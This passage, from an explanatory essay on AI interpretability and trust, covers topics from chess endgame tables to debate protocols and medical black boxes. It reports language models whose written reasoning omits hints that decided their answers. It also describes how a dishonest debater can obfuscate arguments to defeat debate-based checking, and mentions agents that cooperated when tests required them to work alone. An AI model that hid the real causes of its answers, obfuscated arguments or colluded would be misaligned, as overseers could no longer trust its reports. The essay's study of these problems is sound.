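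These ideas are not enough to find the best move in every one of the four million positions. Books recommend some winning methods that are slightly slower than the table's, because a systematic method is easier to remember. Grandmasters who know the theory can still make mistakes. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich had the queen but let Dmitry Jakovenko force a draw. The ideas are still useful, because a player doesn't need to win in the fewest possible moves.

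Thompson's table was an unusually good subject for this kind of study. It never changed, it was always right, and anyone with access to it could test an idea against every position. Players already had words for much of what they found, such as "fork" and "rank". Even so, an explanation that came years later would have been useless to someone who had to understand the table's moves during the games in Toronto, and Wiener had this concern about machines in general.

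### Michie's remedy

Michie and Johnston wanted programmers to build systems inside the human window from the start. They thought it worth giving up some performance to make a program understandable, because machines were getting cheaper and people were not. The opposing view is that a machine should use whatever method suits it best, since its strengths are so different from a brain's. Michie and Johnston agreed that this gives the most efficient machine.

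Michie and Johnston argued that a program has to use concepts its users share, which they called a conceptual interface. They compared merely providing a friendlier screen to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the Earth is in the way. Their model was the rule-based expert system, which applies rules collected from human specialists. Mycin, a medical program of this kind, could show a doctor how it had reached a conclusion. Doctors were much less willing to use another program, which diagnosed acute abdominal pain without giving explanations. They used it only under pressure from their superiors, despite its potential to save lives.

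Michie and Johnston thought explanations were essential for problems so difficult that people and machines must solve them together, and for decisions that affect people's lives or the whole economy. They did not demand explanations for everything. A manager may be happy with a scheduling program without knowing how it works, as long as the schedules are good.

Van Emden and Vellino suggest that programmers might not have to give up any efficiency. A full table uses a lot of memory and a full search uses a lot of processing, so if memory and processing both cost money, the cheapest program should lie somewhere in between, where the human window is. They admit that this argument needs an idealised market in the case of Thompson's ending, because even the cheapest real computer can now store the whole table.

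A bigger problem with relying on resource use is that a program of intermediate size may be unintelligible. A neural network also lies between the extremes, since it stores far fewer numbers than there are possible inputs and does a fixed amount of computation on each one. Its training rewards accurate outputs but does not require the weights to match concepts that people already have. Designers who want a conceptual interface have to aim for one or look for suitable concepts after training.

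### People in the control room

Michie worried less about chess than about people who have to supervise a machine they cannot follow. His example, retold by van Emden and Vellino, was a steel mill that the Dutch company Hoogovens automated in the 1970s. The mill passed hot slabs of steel through a series of rollers, and each roller had to run faster than the one before. Any error could stop the whole line, at great expense. Operators did not control the speeds well enough, so the company put a computer in charge. When the results were still disappointing, it brought the operators back to watch the computer and override it if something seemed to be going wrong.

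The operators could not understand what the line did under computer control. They were tempted to intervene when it was working as intended, and once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have. This is one case, reported secondhand, and better training or instruments might have helped. But it illustrates Wiener's point about off switches, because the operators could not tell a fault from an unfamiliar way of doing the job properly.

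Michie and Johnston described similar problems in other control rooms. If an air traffic system suddenly sends a group of flights to Dallas, its supervisors need to know whether it has found a good reason or broken down. Berliner and Day might likewise have wondered whether the program had blundered when it separated its king and rook. If an air defence system reports 20 missiles on the way, the officer in charge has to find out what evidence the report is based on before ordering a response. Michie and Johnston wanted such decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable", meaning that the person could examine the grounds for a decision and show that those grounds were wrong.

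Giving people more information can make them worse at supervising a system. Michie and Johnston say that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station made more mistakes during the 1979 accident because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them. They suggest that regulators might one day refuse to certify a system that many people depend on if its strategies are too complex to understand.

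### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search through possible continuations. People had already found some patterns by studying its games, such as its tendency to advance pawns at the sides of the board. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the system for ideas that human players did not yet have.

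For each position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, represented by a vector v. A position's score for the concept is then a weighted sum of the numbers in its list. To find a vector, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that the concept constraints hold

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Making it small sets many entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The constraints make the vector separate cases that show the concept from cases that don't. For a concept that appears in a single position, the cases are positions with and without it. For a concept that motivates a plan, they are sequences of moves, including those AlphaZero preferred and those it considered but rejected.

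Schut and colleagues then applied two filters. They kept a concept only if another AI system, which did not already know it, could learn it from examples and use it to perform better. They also required the concept's vector to contain information present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games but missing from its representation of human games.

The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters and compared how often the players found AlphaZero's moves before and after studying examples of its choices. All four improved. In one example, most players would continue an attack on one side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such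 plans.

A sample of four is very small. If studying the examples made no difference and each player was equally likely to do better or worse afterwards, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. Comparing scores before and after also cannot show by itself what caused a gain. The grandmasters may have learned a particular concept, or they may just have learned to look for quieter and stranger moves than usual.

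The study also reveals little about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues write that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but they had discarded the concepts that another machine could not learn from examples. A linear vector may also miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way. Their results are still encouraging because they suggest that the best human players can learn at least some of a superhuman system's ideas.

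Nobody had to put these concepts into words, because Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples, which few other people have. This method could not teach a control-room operator or a bank customer who has been refused a loan. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero differs from people less in the concepts it has than in when it applies them, because human players have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions. If so, a list of the system's concepts would not be enough to explain its moves.

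### Tracing a language model's steps

In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a strict test of whether people can understand a model. He called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Researchers also use "simulatability" for what less demanding experiments measure, which is whether an explanation helps someone guess a model's next answer.

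By Lipton's test, the size of a model matters more than its type. A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, passes if it has ten branches but not if it has 100,000. A tiny neural network may be easier to work through than the larger tree. A language model that requires 6,300 years of arithmetic for one token fails. Any explanation of it that people can use has to leave out nearly all of the calculation.

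Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts they can leave out. In 2025 a team at Anthropic published a study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they traced outputs as follows:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using "features", patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. For a particular prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
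3. They removed the small contributions and grouped similar features, which left a diagram that a person could read.
4. They changed some of the features in the original model to check whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the diagram showed features for Texas between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer to "Sacramento".

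The team reported that its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. That figure is not the share of the model's behaviour that the researchers understood, because they chose the prompts themselves, many of them short and simple, and even a successful diagram captured only part of the calculation. Understanding one diagram could take a few hours. At two hours per token, a full account of a 500-token reply would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of office work. Researchers can investigate a few crucial tokens this way, but nobody could check a model's replies this way as it produces them.

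### The smallest explanation

In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is for a computer to find the simplest explanation of a decision. They defined a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the input is. The smallest such set is a natural candidate for an explanation.

Suppose a lender gives an applicant five points for having a job, three for owning a home and two for never having defaulted, and approves anyone with at least six. An applicant who meets all three conditions is approved. Her job and home would be enough even if she had defaulted, because they give her eight points. No single fact is enough, so these two together are a smallest sufficient reason for the approval. For any scoring system of this kind, a computer can quickly find such a reason by adding facts one at a time, starting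 with those that matter most, until they guarantee the result.

Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is much harder for other models. It is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people often recommend because they are easy to understand, and under standard assumptions it is harder still for neural networks with several layers. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ sets of facts to consider, and checking whether one set guarantees the decision may mean considering every combination of the remaining facts. For a neural network, this check is like proving a property of the network, which is also intractable in the worst case.

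In 2025 Federico Adolfi and colleagues found similar results for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit that produces the behaviour on its own is intractable in general, and many versions of the problem stay hard even when researchers restrict the network or accept a circuit close to the smallest.

These results are about the worst case, and a trained network may be easier to analyse than the networks in the proofs. An explanation also only has to be small enough to understand, not the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues show that a weaker kind of circuit is easy to find. To explain one output, a researcher can switch off a network's units one by one until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The remaining circuit still gives the original output, and at least one of its units is essential. But the circuit may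 contain almost the whole network, and then it explains very little.

An approximate explanation can be much shorter, like the four phases of Thompson's ending, but it will be wrong in some cases. A chess player who follows one may take a few extra moves to win. An explanation of a credit model that holds for 99 per cent of applicants could be wrong about the applicant who has complained. The designers can reduce this risk by testing whether the explanation is right for cases like hers, not only on average.

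### The model's own account

A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary English, which takes far less effort than tracing its calculations. The explanation may be false even if the answer is correct. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding six and nine and carrying the one. It had probably learned to give this explanation from people's writing about arithmetic, and had learned separately how to add.

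Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more informative than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. A network can perform only a fixed number of successive steps for each token, so if a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to put intermediate results into the text. Researchers can change part of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on that part.

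Even so, the written reasoning may leave out something that decided the answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese company, about 39 per cent. Somebody who read only the reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument for the answer and missed the real cause.

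A model needs written reasoning more for long tasks than for questions like these, so the text may reveal more about how the model carried them out. But the text is also longer. People could read each message in the record of the Hugging Face attack, but the whole record, like the printout of a full chess search, was more than the investigators could take in.

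## Can anyone trust a decision they could not have computed?

People can have good reasons to trust a decision they could not have worked out themselves. They may know the system's goal and how well it achieves it, be able to check its answer, or have a long record of its earlier decisions. But they can know the goal without knowing the side effects, a check covers only the questions someone thought to ask, and a record is a guide only to similar cases.

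### Expecting a win without predicting a move

A club player who faces a grandmaster cannot say what the grandmaster will play, but can say who will probably win. The rating system that chess federations use puts a number on this. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 0.99. Calculating these scores doesn't require predicting any moves.

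The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty is that an author can't predict what a much cleverer character would do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves, at least "without machine aid".

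A reader's comment on the page points out that people could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and its programmers could run a copy. Vinge's principle is about what an unaided person with limited time can compute in practice. It fails in simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people know the best moves.

Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show how someone can be unsure of the moves but confident of the result. Suppose a player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any given position, the player's forecast is the same for both programs, yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue. The player should also suspect that a surprising move by Deep Blue is stronger than it looks, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is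 probably a blunder.

People's reaction to a strange decision should therefore depend on what they already know about the system. Someone who knew that Thompson's chess table contained only best moves had reason to take its odd rook moves seriously, but the operators at the Hoogovens steel mill had no such assurance about their computer.

Deep Blue's programmers also had unusually good reason to be sure of its aim, because they had written the rule it used to choose moves. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes how they reasoned about the program's search of possible games and concluded that it was trying to win. The designers of a trained neural network have to infer its aim from the training goal and its behaviour, which is much weaker evidence.

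Knowing the aim is enough in chess partly because nothing outside the board is at stake. Suppose a hospital uses a very capable system to shorten its waiting list. The system could schedule more operations or remove patients who are slow to answer letters. Someone who knows its aim and ability can predict that the list will get shorter, but not which method the system will use.

### Yampolskiy's proof

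Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
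4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof is weakest where it infers that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions must be as intelligent as it is. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program can predict all its moves without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy might reply that the person and the computer together are as smart as the program. That may be so, but he defines a superintelligence only as smarter than any person, not as smarter than any person with a computer. At most, the proof rules out prediction by an unaided person in a reasonable time.

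It also rules out less than its conclusion suggests. Even if nobody can predict *all* of a system's decisions, people may still be able to predict many of them. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict that move with certainty.

Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, and he cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse descriptions of cellular automata as a practical demonstration of predictability. He also quotes people who are more optimistic than he is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that we might forecast how a superintelligence will shape the world from the values of the people who create it. This works only if the creators manage to give the system their values, so we can't use it to show that they will. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics at least rule out some futures.

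Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow, because a guarantee about a system need not predict its actions. A short piece of code can ensure that Deep Blue's next move is legal even if nobody knows what the move will be. Melo and colleagues' extra line of code keeps a network's output between 0 and 1 whatever its weights are. Nobody knows how to write such a guarantee for "never harms anyone", but the obstacles are defining harm and foreseeing consequences, which the proof does not address.

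### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A person who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order finds the first one, 83, on the 23rd attempt. Anyone who is told that the factors are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that lets someone check an answer with far less work than finding it took. The check is equally reliable whether the factors come from a mathematician, someone dishonest or a machine that nobody understands.

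The advantage of checking an answer over computing it grows with the size of the problem. There are 400-digit numbers that nobody can factor with existing computers. But given two 200-digit factors, a person can check them by long multiplication, using about 40,000 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. At one a second, the multiplications would take about 11 hours.

Many useful answers are easy to check in this way. A clerk can go through an exam timetable to confirm that no student has two exams at once. Someone can check that a delivery route costs less than £1,000 by adding up the cost of each part. A simple program can check that a formal proof is valid by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

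Checking that an answer is the best one is usually harder, because it means ruling out all the others. Sometimes there is a certificate for this too. Suppose a workshop has 8 hours of cutting time and 7 hours of assembly time. A chair needs one hour of cutting and two of assembly, and a table needs two hours of cutting and one of assembly. A program recommends two chairs and three tables as the plan that produces the most items. The owner can check this without considering any other plan, because every item takes three hours in total and the workshop has 15 hours, so it can't make more than five items. Every linear programming problem that has a best solution also has a certificate of this kind.

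To show that a chess position is won, a player would have to answer every possible defence. If the opponent always has ten legal replies and the win takes 12 of the player's own moves, the full list of answers contains about 10¹¹ moves. For generalised chess, which allows boards of any size, nobody knows a short certificate that a move is best, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

Other decisions have no certificate because they depend on facts that nobody has yet. A lender may have to wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and if it refuses the loan, it will never know whether the applicant would have repaid. Even a perfect certificate covers only the property that was checked, so a timetable certified as free of clashes may still give one student four exams in a day.

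### Letting two systems argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to check answers that have no short certificate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who could not settle the question alone. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to examine the points where they disagree.

Suppose a system claims to know the total of 1,024 payments, and the judge has time to look up only one. The debate goes as follows:

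1. The first system states a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the claimed total.
2. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The second system points to a wrong half.
3. The first system splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way.
4. After ten rounds only one payment is left, and the judge looks it up.

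A false total must lead to a false claim about some payment, and a competent opponent can trace the error to that claim. The same method works for a claim that a chess position is won. One system plays the winning side and the other chooses the defence, so the judge watches a single game instead of reading 10¹¹ moves. Irving and his colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to a polynomial amount of work could settle any question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Specialists believe this covers far more questions than short certificates do. With imperfect debaters, a debate's outcome proves less, since a weak defender may lose a position that a perfect one would have held.

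The method also depends on the opponent being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how a dishonest debater can prevent this. The debater breaks a false claim into parts so that only one is false, but neither side can feasibly work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The paper's example, which it credits to Barnes, is testing whether a number is prime. Take a 400-digit number that is the product of two 200-digit primes. A dishonest system claims that it is prime, splits the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and asserts that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. The opponent can be sure that the number is not prime, because quick tests show this without finding the factors. But it has to challenge a specific range, and a guess has only a 1 in 1,000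 chance of being right.

In this case the judge could run the quick test, but many questions have no such test. The judge also can't reject every argument in which the opponent fails to find a flaw. If the number really were prime, an honest system could give the same argument, and there would be no flaw to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes different rules. One system, the prover, still breaks the problem into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to point to an error. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no divisor. A prover that has not located the divisor cannot identify which of these estimates is too high, so hiding the error gives it no advantage. This situation is called computational indistinguishability,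 meaning that no feasible calculation can tell two cases apart.

The prover may try to obfuscate again when the debate moves to one of the parts. The estimator's probability is then off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With 1,000 parts, that is one in a million. Even if all 1,000 estimates were off by this much, the errors would total one in 1,000.

This guarantee holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. The argument from ranges is unstable because it shows that the number is prime if every part is certain, but if every part is only 99.9 per cent likely, we would expect one of them to be false. An honest prover whose number really is prime would therefore have to find a stable argument, and it isn't clear how often important questions have one.

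The theorem covers the rules of the debate, not how trained models will behave in one. The judge still has to answer the last small question correctly, which is easy when it is about a payment but harder when it calls for a moral or political judgement. The two systems must also oppose each other, and designers can't assume that they will. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in tests in which each was supposed to work alone.

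### Opaque processes and reliable ones

When people can neither check an answer nor settle it by debate, they usually ask how often the system has been right before. Philosophers of science have argued about whether a good track record is enough. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every part of it that matters for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

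Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the process. An engineer who knows how a processor works can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", while most people cannot. Humphreys treated human limits as fixed. He thought imagining people with unlimited memory made no more sense than imagining people who can see atoms.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes Humphreys as attributing all opacity in computational science to the need for speed. If a computation ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step, he wrote, it would become transparent. This is plausible for a weather simulation, in which each step applies a known physical equation, but much less so for a language model, because a person could check all its arithmetic and still not know why it produced a particular token.

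If people were justified in believing a result only after surveying every step, they could hardly ever believe a computer. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a version of reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. In Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine, which makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas one good cup from a bad machine is just luck. Durán and Formanek's "computational reliabilism" applies this to computer simulations. Researchers may believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Since they can't establish this by reading through the steps, they rely on four kinds of evidence:

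- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly implements the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that have worked before deserve more trust than untried ones.
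- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek require people to have reasons for thinking that a process is reliable, which Goldman did not, as long as it was reliable. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may give misleading results if a faulty random number generator sets the starting positions. Researchers therefore need some reason to trust the generator and whatever test they used on it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

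Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, but some of the evidence is weaker for trained networks. Engineers can verify that a program multiplies a language model's weights correctly, but no equation specifies the right answers. Agreement between several models is also weaker evidence if they learned from much the same text, because they may make the same mistakes. For these systems, most of the evidence has to come from testing and their record in use.

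### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. Somebody who has seen 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

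| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Average failures per million decisions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

These limits are easy to misread. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 versions that are all this bad, on average one will pass every trial. A customer who sees only that version's record will think it more reliable than it is.

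The trials also have to be independent. If a hospital tests a diagnostic program on 100 nearly identical scans from each of 30 patients, it learns little more from those 3,000 scans than from 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

Most importantly, future cases have to resemble past ones. A delivery robot that has made 3,000 trips in dry weather has no record on ice. The formula does not account for this, because it assumes every trial is drawn from the same population. Tests that a model can distinguish from real use may not resemble it closely enough either.

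### Rare errors that matter a great deal

Humphreys accepted that success rates are important, but thought reliabilists paid too little attention to how bad the errors are. Durán illustrates the objection with a program that identifies suspects from images of their faces and has an excellent record, until it places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The error barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys held that an error this serious can be a reason to stop regarding the program as reliable.

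Durán agrees that this is a real challenge. He answers that such errors happen when one of the indicators of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, so people should set conditions under which they will suspend or revise their trust. He discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch on its first flight in 1996. The rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for its guidance software to store as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. According to Durán, formal verification would have found the error.

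Ariane 5 fits his answer well, because the software's good record came from a different rocket and didn't cover the relevant cases. The face recognition example is harder for him, because some errors will occur even if every check was adequate. Suppose careful testing has shown that the program wrongly matches two faces once in 100,000 comparisons. If the police compare one photograph with ten million others, they should expect about 100 false matches. A single false match would be no reason to revise the estimate of the program's reliability, but the police should have realised from the start that a match was not enough to accuse anyone. The severity of an error affects how low the error rate must be before people rely on a system, but it doesn't change the error rate.

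### Accurate or interpretable?

The most practical version of this argument is in medicine, where critics of opaque systems say that a doctor must be able to justify a recommendation. As London (2019) describes their view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the system, or the expert who uses it, should be able to show how a recommendation follows from the causes of the disease and the principles of treatment.

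London rejects this as a general requirement because medicine often fails to meet it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these treatments helped justified their use. He argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. In an earlier essay, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London pointed out that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate statistical methods that often do better.

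The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in the same year that developers should not use a black-box model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one would do. An interpretable model is one whose workings people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. She objected to the common practice of using a second, simpler model to explain a black box. Nobody would need the black box if the simpler model always agreed with it, and when the two sometimes disagree, people can't be sure that the explanation gives the real reasons in a given case. She also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. In her example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

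London and Rudin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. London's argument gives no reason to prefer a black box when an interpretable model is just as accurate, so the difficult cases are those in which the black box is more accurate. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from data in which each item already has a clear meaning, such as a person's age. Pixels and words are different, and nobody has a short list of rules that can read a scan or write a letter as well as a large neural network.

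A more accurate model does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose a black box is wrong for 50 patients in 1,000 and an interpretable model is wrong for 80. If doctors can read the interpretable model's reasons and catch half its errors, only 40 remain. But they may also overrule it when it is right. If they do that for more than ten patients, the black box leads to fewer errors. Only a trial with real doctors can show which model leads to better decisions.

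Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, take a position between the two. They accept that hospitals can test whether a system is accurate and fair without knowing how it works, but they think transparency has a separate value for doctors. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind for a reason, and she will know about the risk next time. In another case, she might find that the model had relied on a false association and rightly ignore its recommendation.

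Lim and colleagues acknowledge that her patient would have done just as well if she had deferred to an equally accurate black box, so the benefit is what she learns. They cite a study of cardiac arrest patients in which a model linked the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to their outcomes. The finding led researchers to develop a new score for deciding whom to treat with an artificial heart and lung machine. Lim and colleagues do not claim that transparency always outweighs accuracy, and they leave open whether the best black boxes can ever have explanations that are both faithful and short enough to follow.

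Knowing how a system reached a decision also does not show that the decision is right. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It ranked patients by their expected medical costs. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated their needs. Someone could have understood every step of its calculation without noticing that cost is a poor measure of need.

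### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons often don't describe what went on in their heads. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds, then cite the applicant's income as the reason for approving the loan. Nobody expects the officer to show what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a machine should have to give the sort of reasons people give, in terms of beliefs and goals, and that demands to see its "innards" usually go too far.

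Some evidence suggests that people overestimate how well they understand each other. Researchers covered in The Psychologist argue that we "delude ourselves" about this, and that strict transparency rules for more accurate algorithms might do more harm than good. The magazine's writer rightly adds that calling an algorithm "more accurate" requires clear evidence in each field.

Scientists have a similar dispute. Inkeri Koskinen argues that researchers can trust each other's results only if somebody can take responsibility for the instruments, and that nobody can do this properly for an opaque AI system. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and machine opacity are, since scientists also rely on colleagues whose thinking they can't inspect.

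Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two reasons for a double standard that requires more detailed explanations of machine decisions than of human ones. The first is that the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend can leave out what investigators need to know. After the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people, one could say that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But investigators also needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which was faulty. The second reason is that engineers can examine and change a machine's design far more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for how machines decide than for how humans do.

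Their other reason is that some machines have no beliefs that anyone could cite. An image classifier may rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this, so a statement that the system "thought it saw four legs" would be made up. For such systems, they argue, only an explanation of the design is left.

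The argument from the crash is convincing, though it mainly supports access to the design when something goes wrong. The argument about pixels shows that the explanation Zerilli and colleagues want may not exist, but it doesn't show that an account of the design would be more useful. A patient who learns that the decisive quantity was a product of powers of pixel values still doesn't know whether to trust the diagnosis.

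Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives a better reason for treating machines differently. Hill accepts that people are as opaque as machines, but points out that they are opaque in a stable and uniform way. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, and people have watched each other make decisions for thousands of years. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A human loan officer's hidden prejudices will probably be of a familiar kind, whereas a machine may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. If machines were as stable, uniform and safe as people, Hill would hold them to the same standard.

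His point, put in terms of track records, is that the same number of trials supports a narrower conclusion about a model than about a surgeon. An examiner who has seen a surgeon perform 100 operations can also draw on what people know about surgeons, for example that one who can do a difficult operation can usually do an easy one. A model that handles a hard case correctly may fail on an easy one. The surgeon will also be much the same person next month, but when a company replaces its model with a new version, 3,000 trials of the old one without a failure put no upper bound on the new one's failure rate, unless there is evidence that the two behave alike.

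## Which decisions should be handed to systems whose designers cannot follow them?

Handing a decision to a system that nobody can follow is reasonable if there is good evidence that the system decides well, people can stop or undo its mistakes, and somebody has agreed beforehand to answer for them. Philosophers disagree about whether these conditions are enough, and for which decisions. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States mostly let organisations delegate decisions to such systems, but require them to keep records, appoint overseers or give reasons. Experiments suggest that overseers catch fewer mistakes than lawmakers assume.

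### Moor's test of competence

The American philosopher James Moor thought people should settle most of this question by testing. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979), he first addressed the objection that computers don't decide anything, or do so only as a tossed coin does. He countered with Samuel's checkers program, which compares the available moves before selecting one. He also rejected the idea that only the people using the computer decide, arguing that voters use a president to make decisions, yet the president still makes them. He cared about calling what computers do "decisions" because people who refuse to may not notice how much control they have handed over.

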